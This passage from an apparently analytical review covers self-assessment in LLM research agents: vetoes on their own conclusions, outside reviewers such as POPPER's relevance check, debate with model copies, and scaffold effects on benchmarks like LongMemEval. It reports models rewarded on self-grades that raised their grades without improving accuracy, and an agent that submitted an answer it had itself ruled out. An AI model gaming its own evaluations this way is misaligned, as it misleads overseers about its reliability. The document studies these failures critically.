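It's also unclear whether any agent has such a signal. Agolli acknowledges that the existing studies concern whether a model's answers are correct, not whether its reasoning is sound, and that they don't test what happens after a credible warning. Discouragingly, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma kept its answer more often when it could see that the answer was its own, a fact that has no bearing on whether the reasoning was good. The agent that ruled out an isopropyl ester and then submitted one would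 also have done better to follow its own criticism.

However, Agolli cites experiments in which models reviewed their answers without outside feedback and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A strict veto could therefore do real damage. Checking the disputed conclusion seems the better policy whenever a check takes little effort, whether or not the agent has a hidden signal.

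Training an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree isn't a safe alternative, because the agent could learn to approve everything it concludes. Agolli cites a study in which models were rewarded based on their grades of their own work, and the grades rose without a corresponding rise in accuracy.

### Does an outside reviewer do better?

POPPER's relevance check is the clearest case of a separate reviewer helping, since removing it roughly quadrupled the error rate on one set of claims. The reviewer judged only whether each test was relevant, and did so before anyone knew the result, so it couldn't approve a test because of how it turned out. It was more lenient than human raters, rating 85% of a sample of tests as strongly relevant while they passed 77%.

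A well-trained model can judge its own answers as well as a separate judge can, or better. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. After training on HotpotQA, this second model had an AUROC of 0.58 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.68 for the confidence figures from their method of training a model to judge itself. On mathematics, the second model scored 0.78 and their method 0.67, but their method also reached 0.78 when the model first studied worked examples of uncertainty analysis.

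A copy of the same model is an unreliable critic. In He and colleagues' experiments, debating a copy removed the drift in forecasting but not elsewhere. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, debate lowered the average Martingale Score from 0.103 to 0.072 on contested opinions but raised it from 0.086 to 0.143 in paper review. A copy has the same training and usually the same information, so it may share the original's mistakes. A reviewer that can rerun the disputed test has a better chance of finding those mistakes.

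Agolli proposes a more direct experiment using a fixed set of investigations whose soundness is already known. Researchers would compare the veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment with access to more information. Adding a reviewer that repeats the disputed step would show whether outside review is worth the extra resources.

### Can a scaffold make up for a weak model?

Several of these remedies, including the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol's evidence gate and BeliefMem's retained alternatives, change only the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that such changes can help much, because the choice of model explained far more of the variation in their agents' success than the choice of scaffold did.

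But that comparison covered only two simple scaffolds, and the share of variation depends on how different the scaffolds are. Chen and colleagues kept the model fixed and raised its success rate on LongMemEval from 0.148 to 0.608 by changing the scaffold. They also cite an analysis in which stronger and weaker models produced scaffold updates of about the same quality, and take this as a sign that the update procedure matters.

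These results show that scaffolds can greatly affect success, but an agent can succeed more often without treating evidence any better. On LongMemEval, the scaffold determines what the model retrieves from long conversations, and even the control condition scored 0.533 without recording any beliefs. POPPER's results with Claude Haiku 3.5 also support Ríos-García and colleagues, because a careful procedure failed badly when the model using it was too weak.

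A scaffold can make an agent record its prediction before the result arrives, keep contrary evidence on file and count every test. It can't ensure that the agent recognises which tests are relevant or reads the results correctly. To measure how much these rules help, researchers could give the same agent Zhang and Li's reversed datasets with and without the rules, and count how often it follows the data.
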